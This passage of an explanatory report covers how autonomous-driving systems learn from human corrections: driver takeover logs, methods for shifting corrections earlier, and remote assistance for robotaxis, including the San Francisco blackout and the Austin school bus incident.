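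change in θ = (v · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · v + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, μ is the change in weight that a language model infers from the words, and v is the uncertainty of that inference. Λ sets how strongly the weight resists change. The language model identifies which features the words concern, and Λ is low for these and high for the rest.

Suppose the person in the earlier example says "keep it lower" while pushing the cup down and accidentally towards the laptop. For height, let Λ = 0.5, v = 2 and μ = −1. The weight changes by (2 × (−0.3) − 1) / (0.5 × 2 + 1) = −0.8, which lies between the −0.6 from the push alone and the −1 from the words alone.

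For distance from the laptop, which the person didn't mention, let Λ = 50, v = 2 and μ = 0. The weight changes by (2 × (−0.1)) / (50 × 2 + 1), or about −0.002. The push alone changed it by −0.2, so adding three words to the push prevents nearly all of the unintended learning.

In a driving simulation with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with steering corrections alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. Using words only to select which weights to update gave an error of 0.30, so the language model's estimate of how much to change them also helped reduce the error.

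A version of QuickLAP that left the push out of the formula did almost as well in simulation. However, its language model still received a description of what the push had changed, and the simulated remarks referred quite directly to the robot's features. When 15 non-experts taught a simulated car, the full method learned more accurate weights than either this version or learning from steering alone. The participants often made remarks such as "move to the right lane", which describe a movement but not the reason for it, and QuickLAP then relied more on their steering.

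Speech also takes time to process. In the studies by Abi Nader and colleagues, recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 40 to 80 metres in that time, so in an emergency the driver has to steer first and explain afterwards. The researchers expect faster models to reduce the delay to less than a second.

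## Driver takeovers as training data for self-driving cars

Many cars now steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. Drivers rarely explain why they take back control, and the only lasting evidence of a takeover is what the car recorded. A carmaker can collect these records from ordinary journeys without asking anyone to demonstrate how to drive, but it then has to work out which takeovers followed a mistake by the car and when the mistake began.

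### What a takeover log contains

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes logs from a production driving system used in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Whenever a driver or safety tester takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after it. The log contains camera images, laser scans, the paths the system planned and what the person did next. Navigation problems, such as a missed right turn, accounted for 35.8% of takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacles for 22.3%.

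Driver takeovers provide on-policy data because the car's own driving led to each situation. To show the value of such feedback, Ren and colleagues cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles*, which Haohan Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. But Ren and colleagues warn that drivers may take over when the car's plan was reasonable, or correct it only after something has gone wrong.

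### Takeovers that correct nothing

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, mostly in North America. About two-thirds came from factory-fitted systems and the rest from openpilot, an open-source alternative.

In 60% of the takeovers, the driver was turning (4,192), stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar (3,090), or changing lanes (2,581). Many of these drivers wanted to do something the system could not do. A policy trained as if every takeover corrected a mistake might learn that driving straight through a junction is wrong, because so many drivers took over there to turn.

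The same movement can be a correction in one car and not in another. The system Ren and colleagues describe follows a route, so a driver who takes over to turn right may well be correcting it. Takeovers can be hard to classify even for people watching the video. When members of the research team relabelled 325 of Wang and Zhou's clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time.

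Wang and Zhou then examined 6,206 takeovers in which the car had been staying in its lane or following another vehicle. To find out whether the car's driving had prompted these takeovers, they fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over. They used the model to simulate how a person would have driven in the second before each takeover, then compared the simulated looming (the closing speed divided by the gap to the vehicle ahead) with the car's.

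Drivers were more likely to take over when looming was greater than the model predicted. Each additional 0.01 per second of difference raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. But adding this difference to a statistical model that already included speed and current looming improved its ability to identify takeovers only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The timing of a takeover provides some evidence about how the car was driving, but much of it remains unexplained. The study can't show how many takeovers were unnecessary, because nobody knows what would have happened if the system had stayed in control.

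### Corrections that come late

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger can keep growing after the takeover begins.

Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the system switched off was below the lowest in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

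This doesn't mean that drivers made things worse. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, the time to collision starts to rise only when the driver brakes harder than

(closing speed)² / gap = 8² / 20 = 3.2 m/s²

A driver who has just touched the pedal is not yet braking hard enough to stop the time to collision from falling, even though the driver is responding correctly. A training program that evaluated the correction by the first second of the record would wrongly label the correction a failure.

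Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the car's logged signals or appeared in them late or inconsistently. If the policy relied on the same signals, the driver was responding to a vehicle the policy could not reliably detect, so copying the driver's braking would not have taught the policy when to brake.

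### What goes wrong when a policy copies the log

The policy of Ren and colleagues plans six seconds ahead. It learns to copy a driving log by predicting, at each moment, the path the car took over the next six seconds. If a takeover begins within those six seconds, the path combines the car's own driving with the driver's correction.

Suppose a street cleaner steps into the road, and the driver takes over and swerves 30 seconds into the recording. In the six-second path that starts at second 27, the car heads towards the cleaner for three seconds and then swerves away for three. A policy that copies this path learns to drive at the cleaner and swerve late. If the takeover was unnecessary, the policy instead learns to abandon a sound plan.

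Sirius leaves the moments before a takeover out of training. Ren and colleagues keep them but try to replace the recorded path with a better one.

### Moving the correction earlier

Their method has five steps:

1. A program makes five copies of the recorded path, in which the driver's correction starts 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier.
2. It adds the 32 paths the policy proposes for the same moment and three random variants of each. With the recorded path, this makes 134 candidates.
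3. A second network, the scorer, learns to rate the candidates.
4. The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if its score is more than 0.1 higher.
5. The policy trains on the resulting targets. Only the parts that propose paths and choose between them change.

The program calculates each point on a shifted path as

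point k = p(0.1k + Δ) − p(Δ), for k = 1 to 60

where p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now and Δ is the shift. Subtracting p(Δ) makes the shifted path start where the car is now. In the example of the street cleaner, a shift of 2.5 seconds makes the swerve begin half a second into the path instead of three seconds into it.

A shifted path may be unusable. On a sharp bend, for example, starting the same movement two seconds earlier could take the car over the kerb. The program rejects a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s or its initial heading by more than 30°. It then uses a random variation of the recorded path instead. The policy's own proposals are also used as alternatives, and are especially useful when the takeover was unnecessary.

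The scorer learns from 11,162 takeover logs. During normal driving and after takeovers, it learns to give the highest score to whichever candidate is closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson has only a tenth of its usual weight, and training adds a penalty:

L = log(1 + exp(s_rec − s_alt))

Here s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s_alt is a type of average of the other candidates' scores. If the recorded path scores one point above this average, the penalty is 1.31, and if it scores one point below, the penalty is 0.31. This trains the scorer to rate the recorded path lower, because it was probably poor, without specifying which alternative was right. Ren and colleagues took this idea from Action Preference Optimization.

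The scorer replaced about 34% of the targets in the six-second window. It kept the recorded path as the target in the rest, so the method does not assume that every takeover followed a mistake.

### Results on reconstructed scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the updated policy in scenes reconstructed from takeover logs they had kept out of training. They used 4D Gaussian splatting, which builds a moving three-dimensional scene from recorded sensor data, so the simulator can show the policy what it would see if it took a different path. A run succeeded if it passed automated checks, including checks for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. The table shows success rates on the 587 scenes that worked for every method:

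| Situation | Scenes | Before | Direct copying | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

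Direct copying helped overall, so even flawed takeovers contained useful information. But it made the policy slightly worse when another vehicle cut in (a loss of five scenes) and when the car had to pass an obstacle (a loss of one). The deployed policy already handled most cut-ins, so imitating late or unnecessary reactions could do more harm there. Three of the other four methods tested also did worse than the deployed policy on cut-ins.

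The new method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the original policy and 37 more than direct copying. In one scene, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original policy braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the updated policy braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

Ren and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time. The number of valid scenes varied slightly between these tests:

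| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.4–81.5% |
| No random variants of the policy's proposals | 73.2% |
| Five random variants per proposal instead of three | 78.6% |
| Correction shifted by 0.5 seconds only | 75.3% |
| Corrections shifted by up to 1.5 seconds | 75.9% |
| Scorer trained without the penalty | 77.2% |
| Targets replaced without the time limit or the margin | 79.4% |

Adding shifts of 1 and 1.5 seconds made little difference, while adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised success by more than five percentage points. This suggests that many corrections came at least two seconds too late. However, the results also depend on other choices, and adding more random variants lowered success by almost three points. Ren and colleagues don't report shifts longer than 2.5 seconds.

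The last row supports their caution about replacing targets. Without the limits, the scorer replaced 78% of the recorded paths, more than twice as many as with them, and the policy did slightly worse.

### What the reconstructed scenes leave out

Other vehicles in these scenes repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the updated policy brakes early, a vehicle behind it does not slow down, and an oncoming vehicle does not give way even if a real driver would have. This can make the policy look worse than it is, or better if, for instance, a gap stays open that a real driver would have closed.

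The test scenes come from the same kind of logs as the training data, and there are no separate results for unfamiliar cities or weather. All the scenes are difficult, so the results don't show whether routine driving got worse. Because none of the other methods used an equal amount of ordinary driving in place of the takeover logs, the comparison doesn't show whether takeover logs or ordinary driving make better training data.

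Shifting a correction earlier can also make it depend on something the driver couldn't yet have seen. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van and the driver brakes a second later. If the program makes the braking 2.5 seconds earlier, the policy would have to brake 1.5 seconds before the child appeared. Slowing down near parked vans may be sensible, but the policy shouldn't brake hard beside every one.

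The scorer should reduce this problem because it scores each path using only what the car could detect at the time. But on 15,202 moments of expert driving without takeovers, the path it chose was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's, compared with 0.33 metres for the closest candidate. The test also didn't measure how well it scores paths in the moments before a takeover, which are the only moments where it changes the training targets.

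### Asking why the driver took over

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to identify the cause of a takeover before training on it. Their work continues a project from *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case*, in which Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) aimed to improve a policy after a single takeover. Cao and colleagues argued that fixing each case by hand burdens engineers and may conflict with the car's other functions.

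DRARL looks for road users who did something the policy had rarely or never encountered in training. A prediction model trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 predictions of where each road user will be one second later. If the probability of the actual position is below 0.01%, DRARL labels the behaviour unfamiliar. It traces each road user's movements back from the takeover and treats the first unfamiliar moment as the start of the cause. If it finds none, it discards the case.

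For example, a pedestrian who seemed likely to wait might suddenly speed up and cross. DRARL then builds a simulation around this event. The pedestrian speeds up as recorded in some runs and behaves normally in others. This variation should teach the policy to react to the danger without stopping for every pedestrian.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in CARLA, a driving simulator. They had 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cut in, and they trained on at most five of each type.

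After training on plain replays of these cases, the policy collided in 45% of the crossing tests. When DRARL's simulation started from a randomly chosen cause, collisions fell to 12%, but the car got stuck in 39% of tests. With the identified cause, the car had no collisions and got through in 82% of tests. In the cutting-in tests, collisions fell from 42% with plain replays to 6%.

The policy hardly improved when Zhou and colleagues treated the takeover itself as the start of the cause. This supports Ren and colleagues' finding that the seconds before the driver acts are the most useful to learn from.

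The evidence that DRARL can recognise unnecessary takeovers is weaker. DRARL correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 test cases, but these were moments of normal driving that the researchers treated as if someone had taken over. Real drivers may take over unnecessarily because something looks alarming, such as a cyclist wobbling at a safe distance. DRARL could wrongly attribute such a takeover to a failure of the policy, because the cyclist's behaviour is unfamiliar.

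Filtering can also discard useful cases. DRARL detects only unusual behaviour by other road users, so it would find no cause for a takeover when the car misses its turn or drives too close to a kerb. More than a third of the takeovers in Ren and colleagues' logs involved navigation.

### Replaying the takeover

Another way to filter takeovers is to test whether the car would have failed without the driver. In *DTCCL*, a study of self-driving buses, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reconstructed each takeover in a simulator, let the original planner drive, and kept the 756 cases in which it consistently failed. This method requires no theory about the cause, but the simulation must be accurate enough to reproduce the failure.

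DTCCL then makes safe and unsafe variants of each case. A safe variant might move the bus slightly or remove a car that has no effect on it. An unsafe variant might add a braking vehicle ahead or push the bus towards a collision. The network turns the original scene, the safe variant and the unsafe one into lists of numbers, z, z⁺ and z⁻, and training minimises

L = −log( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ)] )

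where sim measures how similar two lists are and τ controls how strongly differences count. The loss falls as the original becomes more similar to the safe variant and less similar to the unsafe one. The planner also learns to copy the driver's corrections, and another term in the loss keeps it close to its previous version.

On more than 2,500 recorded takeover scenes, the overall driving score rose from 44.56 to 69.66 out of 100. Direct copying reached 51.53, and copying with the safe variants reached 51.23, so the improvement seems to come from contrasting safe and unsafe situations. Yang and colleagues report a 48.6% improvement, but their scores show an increase of 35% over direct copying and 56% over the original planner.

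Most of the improvement came from more progress along the route and a longer time to collision. The share of scenes without a collision rose only from 94.6% to 96.5%, and direct copying lowered it very slightly. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the 756 training cases from the test.

A bus returns to the same junctions every day, so learning the details of one place is less of a drawback than it would be for a car. A correction at a difficult left turn can be useful on the next trip even if it doesn't help anywhere else. For the same reason, good results on a bus route are weak evidence of how well the system would drive in an unfamiliar city.

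### Takeovers in a simulator

Researchers can avoid late and unnecessary takeovers by using a program in place of the human driver. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the program has direct access to the position of every vehicle and the state of every traffic light in a simulator. It takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from that of the driving policy being trained. The policy first learns to copy the program's actions, using DAgger, and then learns to prefer them to its own.

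After four rounds, the policy completed 40.8% of the test routes without a violation, up from 25.4%, and then stopped improving. In a comparison of training methods, copying alone reached 29.8%, learning preferences alone reached 33.2% and combining them reached 34.9%, so learning what not to do improved on copying alone.

The policy still did far worse than the expert, which succeeded on 83.5% of routes. One reason is that the policy detected traffic lights but not whether they were red or green. More takeovers would not have solved this problem, because the expert's decision to stop depended on information the policy did not have.

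In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) used human drivers instead. They let a VLA drive in simulation until it crashed or got stuck, then replayed the scene while a person in a virtual-reality headset supervised and took over. They then trained the VLA to prefer the person's actions to its own. On a small subset of a simulated benchmark, its success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

In one case, a pedestrian stepped out from roadside bushes, and the VLA, which had been speeding up, could not stop. The human driver had already slowed down because the bushes blocked the view. After training, the VLA also slowed down in a benchmark scene where a pedestrian ran out in front of a stopped vehicle. The correction seems to have taught it to drive more cautiously where its view is blocked, but one example is not enough to establish this.

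### Real roads, new cities and new weather

Most of these studies use takeovers from real roads or imitate them, but test the updated policy in simulation:

| Study | Source of the takeovers | Where the updated policy was tested | New cities or weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers in three cities | Reconstructed road scenes | No separate test |
| Zhou and colleagues (DRARL) | Robotaxis in two cities | Simulator | No; same map as in training |
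| Yang and colleagues (DTCCL) | Buses on fixed routes | Simulated takeover scenes | No separate test |
| Liu and colleagues (TakeAD) | A program in a simulator | Simulator | Varied towns and weather, but no separate results for unfamiliar ones |
| Fang and colleagues (CoReVLA) | People in virtual reality | Simulator | No separate test |

TakeAD comes closest to testing unfamiliar conditions. Its test routes differed from those where the expert took over. Its average score also rose from 68.2 to 76.7 on a second simulated benchmark, which focuses on hazards hidden from view and which the policy had not trained on. What the policy learned from takeovers therefore carried over to some new situations.

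Ren and colleagues cite *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) as a system that improved in tests on real roads. It uses fleet logs to generate dangerous situations for further training. But Ren and colleagues say such methods rely mainly on simulated rewards or generated demonstrations, so the road tests provide little evidence about the value of drivers' corrections.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes physical tests in which an expert took over. In one scenario, another vehicle cut across the path of the autonomous one, and the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over nine rounds of driving and retraining, the policy went beyond copying the expert and learned to pass behind the other vehicle, which avoided some unnecessary stops. But all nine rounds used the same scenario, so the policy may have learned to handle that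 encounter without getting better at dealing with vehicles that cut in elsewhere.

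## Remote assistance for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so when its software has low confidence about a situation, it can request remote assistance from a person in an operations centre. The software therefore determines when to request a correction, and the correction is normally a piece of information.

### How a car uses an answer

*Fleet response* (2024), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a car at a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car may send a remote agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. If the agent marks a lane as closed, the car takes this into account when planning its path. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use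 a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider.

In the hidden-context model, the human's answer is evidence about the context c and doesn't change the policy. A second car that reaches the cones a minute later may therefore have to ask again, unless the company passes the first answer on to it.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. All their replies are in a single file that opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). According to Waymo's reply, agents do not watch the cars continuously. A car requests help when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and the answer takes seconds on average. The car keeps assessing the scene while it waits and usually resolves the question before the agent responds. It can reject or postpone a suggestion. In one of Waymo's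 videos, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

Other companies do this differently. Motional's cars typically stop or slow right down, then send the agent a proposed plan to approve or change. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take over and drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. This is enough only if few cars need help at the same time.

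### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they should go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to congestion.

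In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo reported that 829 cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It also said that a car asking for confirmation waits until an agent has dealt with the request. On an ordinary day, cars resolve most requests themselves. At the dark junctions, delays in the operations centre kept cars that had asked for confirmation stopped in the street.

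A hypothetical example shows how quickly a backlog can build. Suppose agents can answer 80 requests a minute, and 40 arrive in a normal minute. A power cut raises arrivals to 120 a minute. The queue then grows by 40 a minute, so after ten minutes 400 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 400 / 80 = 5 minutes. If the power comes back at that point and requests return to normal, agents need another ten minutes to clear the queue.

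A waiting car sends no new requests, which in practice would slow the queue's growth. But it may also block other cars, which then need help too.

The agents in this example had twice the capacity they normally needed. That would be ample if the cars' problems were unrelated, because random variation would rarely raise the rate from 40 requests a minute to more than 60. The power cut gave every car in the area the same problem at the same time. Doubling the staff would prevent the queue, but three-quarters of their capacity would go unused on a normal day.

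The order in which agents take requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Agents would need to free the car at the front first, which is difficult if the software handles each car's request separately. Smith was speculating about the cause, and Waymo has since confirmed the backlog but has not confirmed how it ordered the requests. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

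At least three stationary Waymo cars obstructed emergency services that day, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), even though stopping is supposed to be the safe choice for a car that is unsure. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure may count some cars more than once, since it is nearly twice the number of cars in Waymo's filing.

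Waymo then began giving its whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

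This remedy suits the problem well. Each car had requested help with its own junction, but much of the uncertainty came from the outage, and a single message can inform every car of that before any of them requests help. The message can't replace information about individual junctions. Police officers were directing traffic at some of them that day, and a car still has to detect an officer who is holding it back. Waymo's statements describe the change but give no results from a later outage.

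Waymo also said that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment as a precaution and was adjusting them to its current scale. The threshold for requesting confirmation had caused no problems when the fleet was small, but as the fleet grew, the requests overloaded the remote staff.

### The Austin school bus

In the blackout, the answers came too late. Three weeks later, an agent answered a car's question promptly enough but got it wrong.

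Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus was picking up students on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

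Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car had acted correctly before it requested help, and the person's answer led it to commit a violation. Most of the corrections in earlier sections, by contrast, fixed a system's mistake.

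The case also exposes a weakness in the companies' main safeguard, the car's ability to reject bad advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist itself, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because its own assessment was uncertain. The road past the bus may have been physically clear, in which case a collision check would have found no reason to stop.

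A car should give less weight to agents' answers the more often agents make mistakes, as with the unreliable expert in the bandit game, but it should also account for the consequences of a wrong answer. A mistaken "Yes" delays the car for a minute or so behind a parked bus, while a mistaken "No" could kill a child. A second agent could confirm every "No". If each agent erred independently once in 100 answers, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. However, two people looking at the same unclear image may well make the same mistake, and a second opinion adds to the workload that caused the trouble in San Francisco.

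The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The agent was in Michigan, although Waymo also has agents in the Philippines. A slow connection also seems unlikely, since the stop arms were still out when the car set off and the typical delay to Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds.

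### Two causes of the same violation

Waymo had already fixed a fault that made its cars pass school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. After that release, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and drive it on to make room. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and the whole fleet had the corrected software by 17 November.

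That correction stopped cars from putting the bus's progress above the duty to wait. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car in January waited, then moved because of a false answer. The November update could work as intended and still not prevent this. Counting only the buses passed would suggest that the company had failed to fix one problem, when there were at least two.

The incidents continued, and the NTSB added a case from 25 March to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete.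 NHTSA has not yet established whether the update failed or what caused the later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But citations are an incomplete measure. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras, while in Atlanta someone has to see the violation happen.

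These accounts do not indicate that Waymo changed how its cars use agents' answers after the January case. In its reply to Markey, Waymo described correcting the agents instead. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification for that kind of request and must retrain before returning to work. This may make the agent more accurate, but the car does not learn from it.

### Whether the cars learn from the answers

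Remote assistance could produce excellent training data. Each request marks a situation that the car found difficult, and the answer comes with a record of what the car saw. The companies' replies to Markey describe what they do with these records:

| Company | Use of the records |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Reviews sessions to improve its product and internal policies |
| May Mobility | Turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training staff |
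| Motional | Reviewed path plans "can become high-confidence training data" |
| Nuro | Reviews interactions for safety and "continuous improvement" |
| Tesla | Audits selected sessions weekly and coaches staff where necessary |
| Waymo | Logs every interaction, audits them regularly and coaches staff |
| Zoox | Keeps logs for possible reviews and audits staff performance |

Only Motional explicitly says that remote agents' answers can be used to train the driving system, and its wording doesn't establish how often this happens. Motional also reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, which it attributes to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. Because these figures are shares of all interactions, they don't show how often the cars ask for help overall. They also don't show whether the improvement came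 from agents' answers or from ordinary engineering.

There is no public evidence that Waymo's cars learn automatically from agents' answers, though Waymo may train its software on those answers without saying so. Waymo's engineers learned from the blackout by working out what the requests had in common, and they gave the fleet the missing fact. That improvement is lasting, but it depended on people noticing a pattern.

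Automatic learning would risk training cars on wrong answers. If the answer from 12 January were stored as a label, it would teach a car that flashing red lights and extended stop arms do not count as active signals. Later video from the car or footage from the bus's cameras could expose the error, so a company would need to check answers against such evidence before training on them. Motional plans a partial safeguard, which is to use only path plans that a person has reviewed.

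### Advice or driving

The companies argue that remote assistance is safe because nothing urgent depends on it. The car handles braking and evasive manoeuvres itself, so an answer that arrives a second late can't cause a collision. If the connection fails, the car finds a safe place to stop. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, requires that a truck remain safe even if nobody responds to its request. Waymo says an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that its programme followed industry best practice for remote assistance. It also reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. That figure covers the cars and agents together, so it doesn't show how much the agents contribute.

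Koopman rejects the distinction between advising and driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is performing part of the driving task, whoever controls the wheel. He goes further in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, calling the safety case for remote hints "fundamentally broken".

The school bus case supports his narrower point. The car did control its own movements, as Waymo maintains, but its decision to move depended on the agent's answer. A wrong answer that leads to a violation attracts attention while thousands of right ones go unnoticed, so the case doesn't show that remote assistance does more harm than good. Judging the practice would require knowing how often agents err and how often cars would err without them.

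Under the industry's standard levels of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if, while waiting for a response, it simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic in a way a human driver would not. The blackout makes this a practical safety concern as well as a question of classification. A promise that the car will be safe if nobody answers is incomplete if the stopped car can hold up an ambulance.

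### Disclosure and regulation since

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive remote help. Waymo and May Mobility said the figures were commercially confidential. Waymo did disclose its number of agents, their locations and the typical delays. But the SFCTA reported that, at the hearing in San Francisco the following month, Waymo would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity. The worldwide average of 43 cars per agent doesn't show how many agents were free to help in San Francisco that evening.

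Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. He has urged NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. California does have requirements for remote staff, which Zoox says its training meets. Its law AB 1777 also covers how companies must communicate with emergency services and keep cars away from emergency scenes.

To prepare for overload, law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author propose that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reports. Zoox describes a simpler precaution, which is to monitor how busy its agents are and reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. In the invented example, if a third of the cars had somewhere to park, taking them off the road would cut requests from 120 a minute to 80, which the agents could just manage.

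Waymo says that its cars need less help per mile than they used to. Nobody outside the company can check this without the figures, and even a falling rate would be hard to interpret. Cars might request help less often because they can handle more situations, or because engineers have programmed them to stop requesting confirmation. Removing confirmation requests improves the driving only if the actions the cars proposed were already correct.

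## Environments that change faster than the system learns

A correction can improve later attempts only if the policy learns from it while the same conditions still hold. This depends on how long a person takes to react (R), the delay between a correction and the first use of a policy that has learned from it (D), and how long the new condition lasts (L). D includes waiting for enough corrections, training on them, testing the new policy and sending it to the machines.

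### Comparing the times

If L is shorter than R, nobody can help. If L is longer than R but shorter than D, a person can rescue the system, but the lesson arrives too late. Otherwise, the correction can help for at most this share of the condition:

share = 1 − D/L

Suppose a road crew closes a street for two hours, a driver takes over straight away, and the carmaker's update takes a week. D is 84 times as long as L, so the update does nothing for this closure. It may even do harm, because the cars would learn to avoid a street that reopened 166 hours earlier. If the street is closed for two months, the same update can help for 1 − 7/60 = 88% of the closure. The table compares some illustrative delays:

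| How the correction takes effect | D | Two-hour closure | Two-month closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken correction that changes the next movement | 5 seconds | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| New version of the policy after a few attempts | 10 minutes | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Overnight retraining | 12 hours | 0% | 99% |
| Weekly update | 7 days | 0% | 88% |

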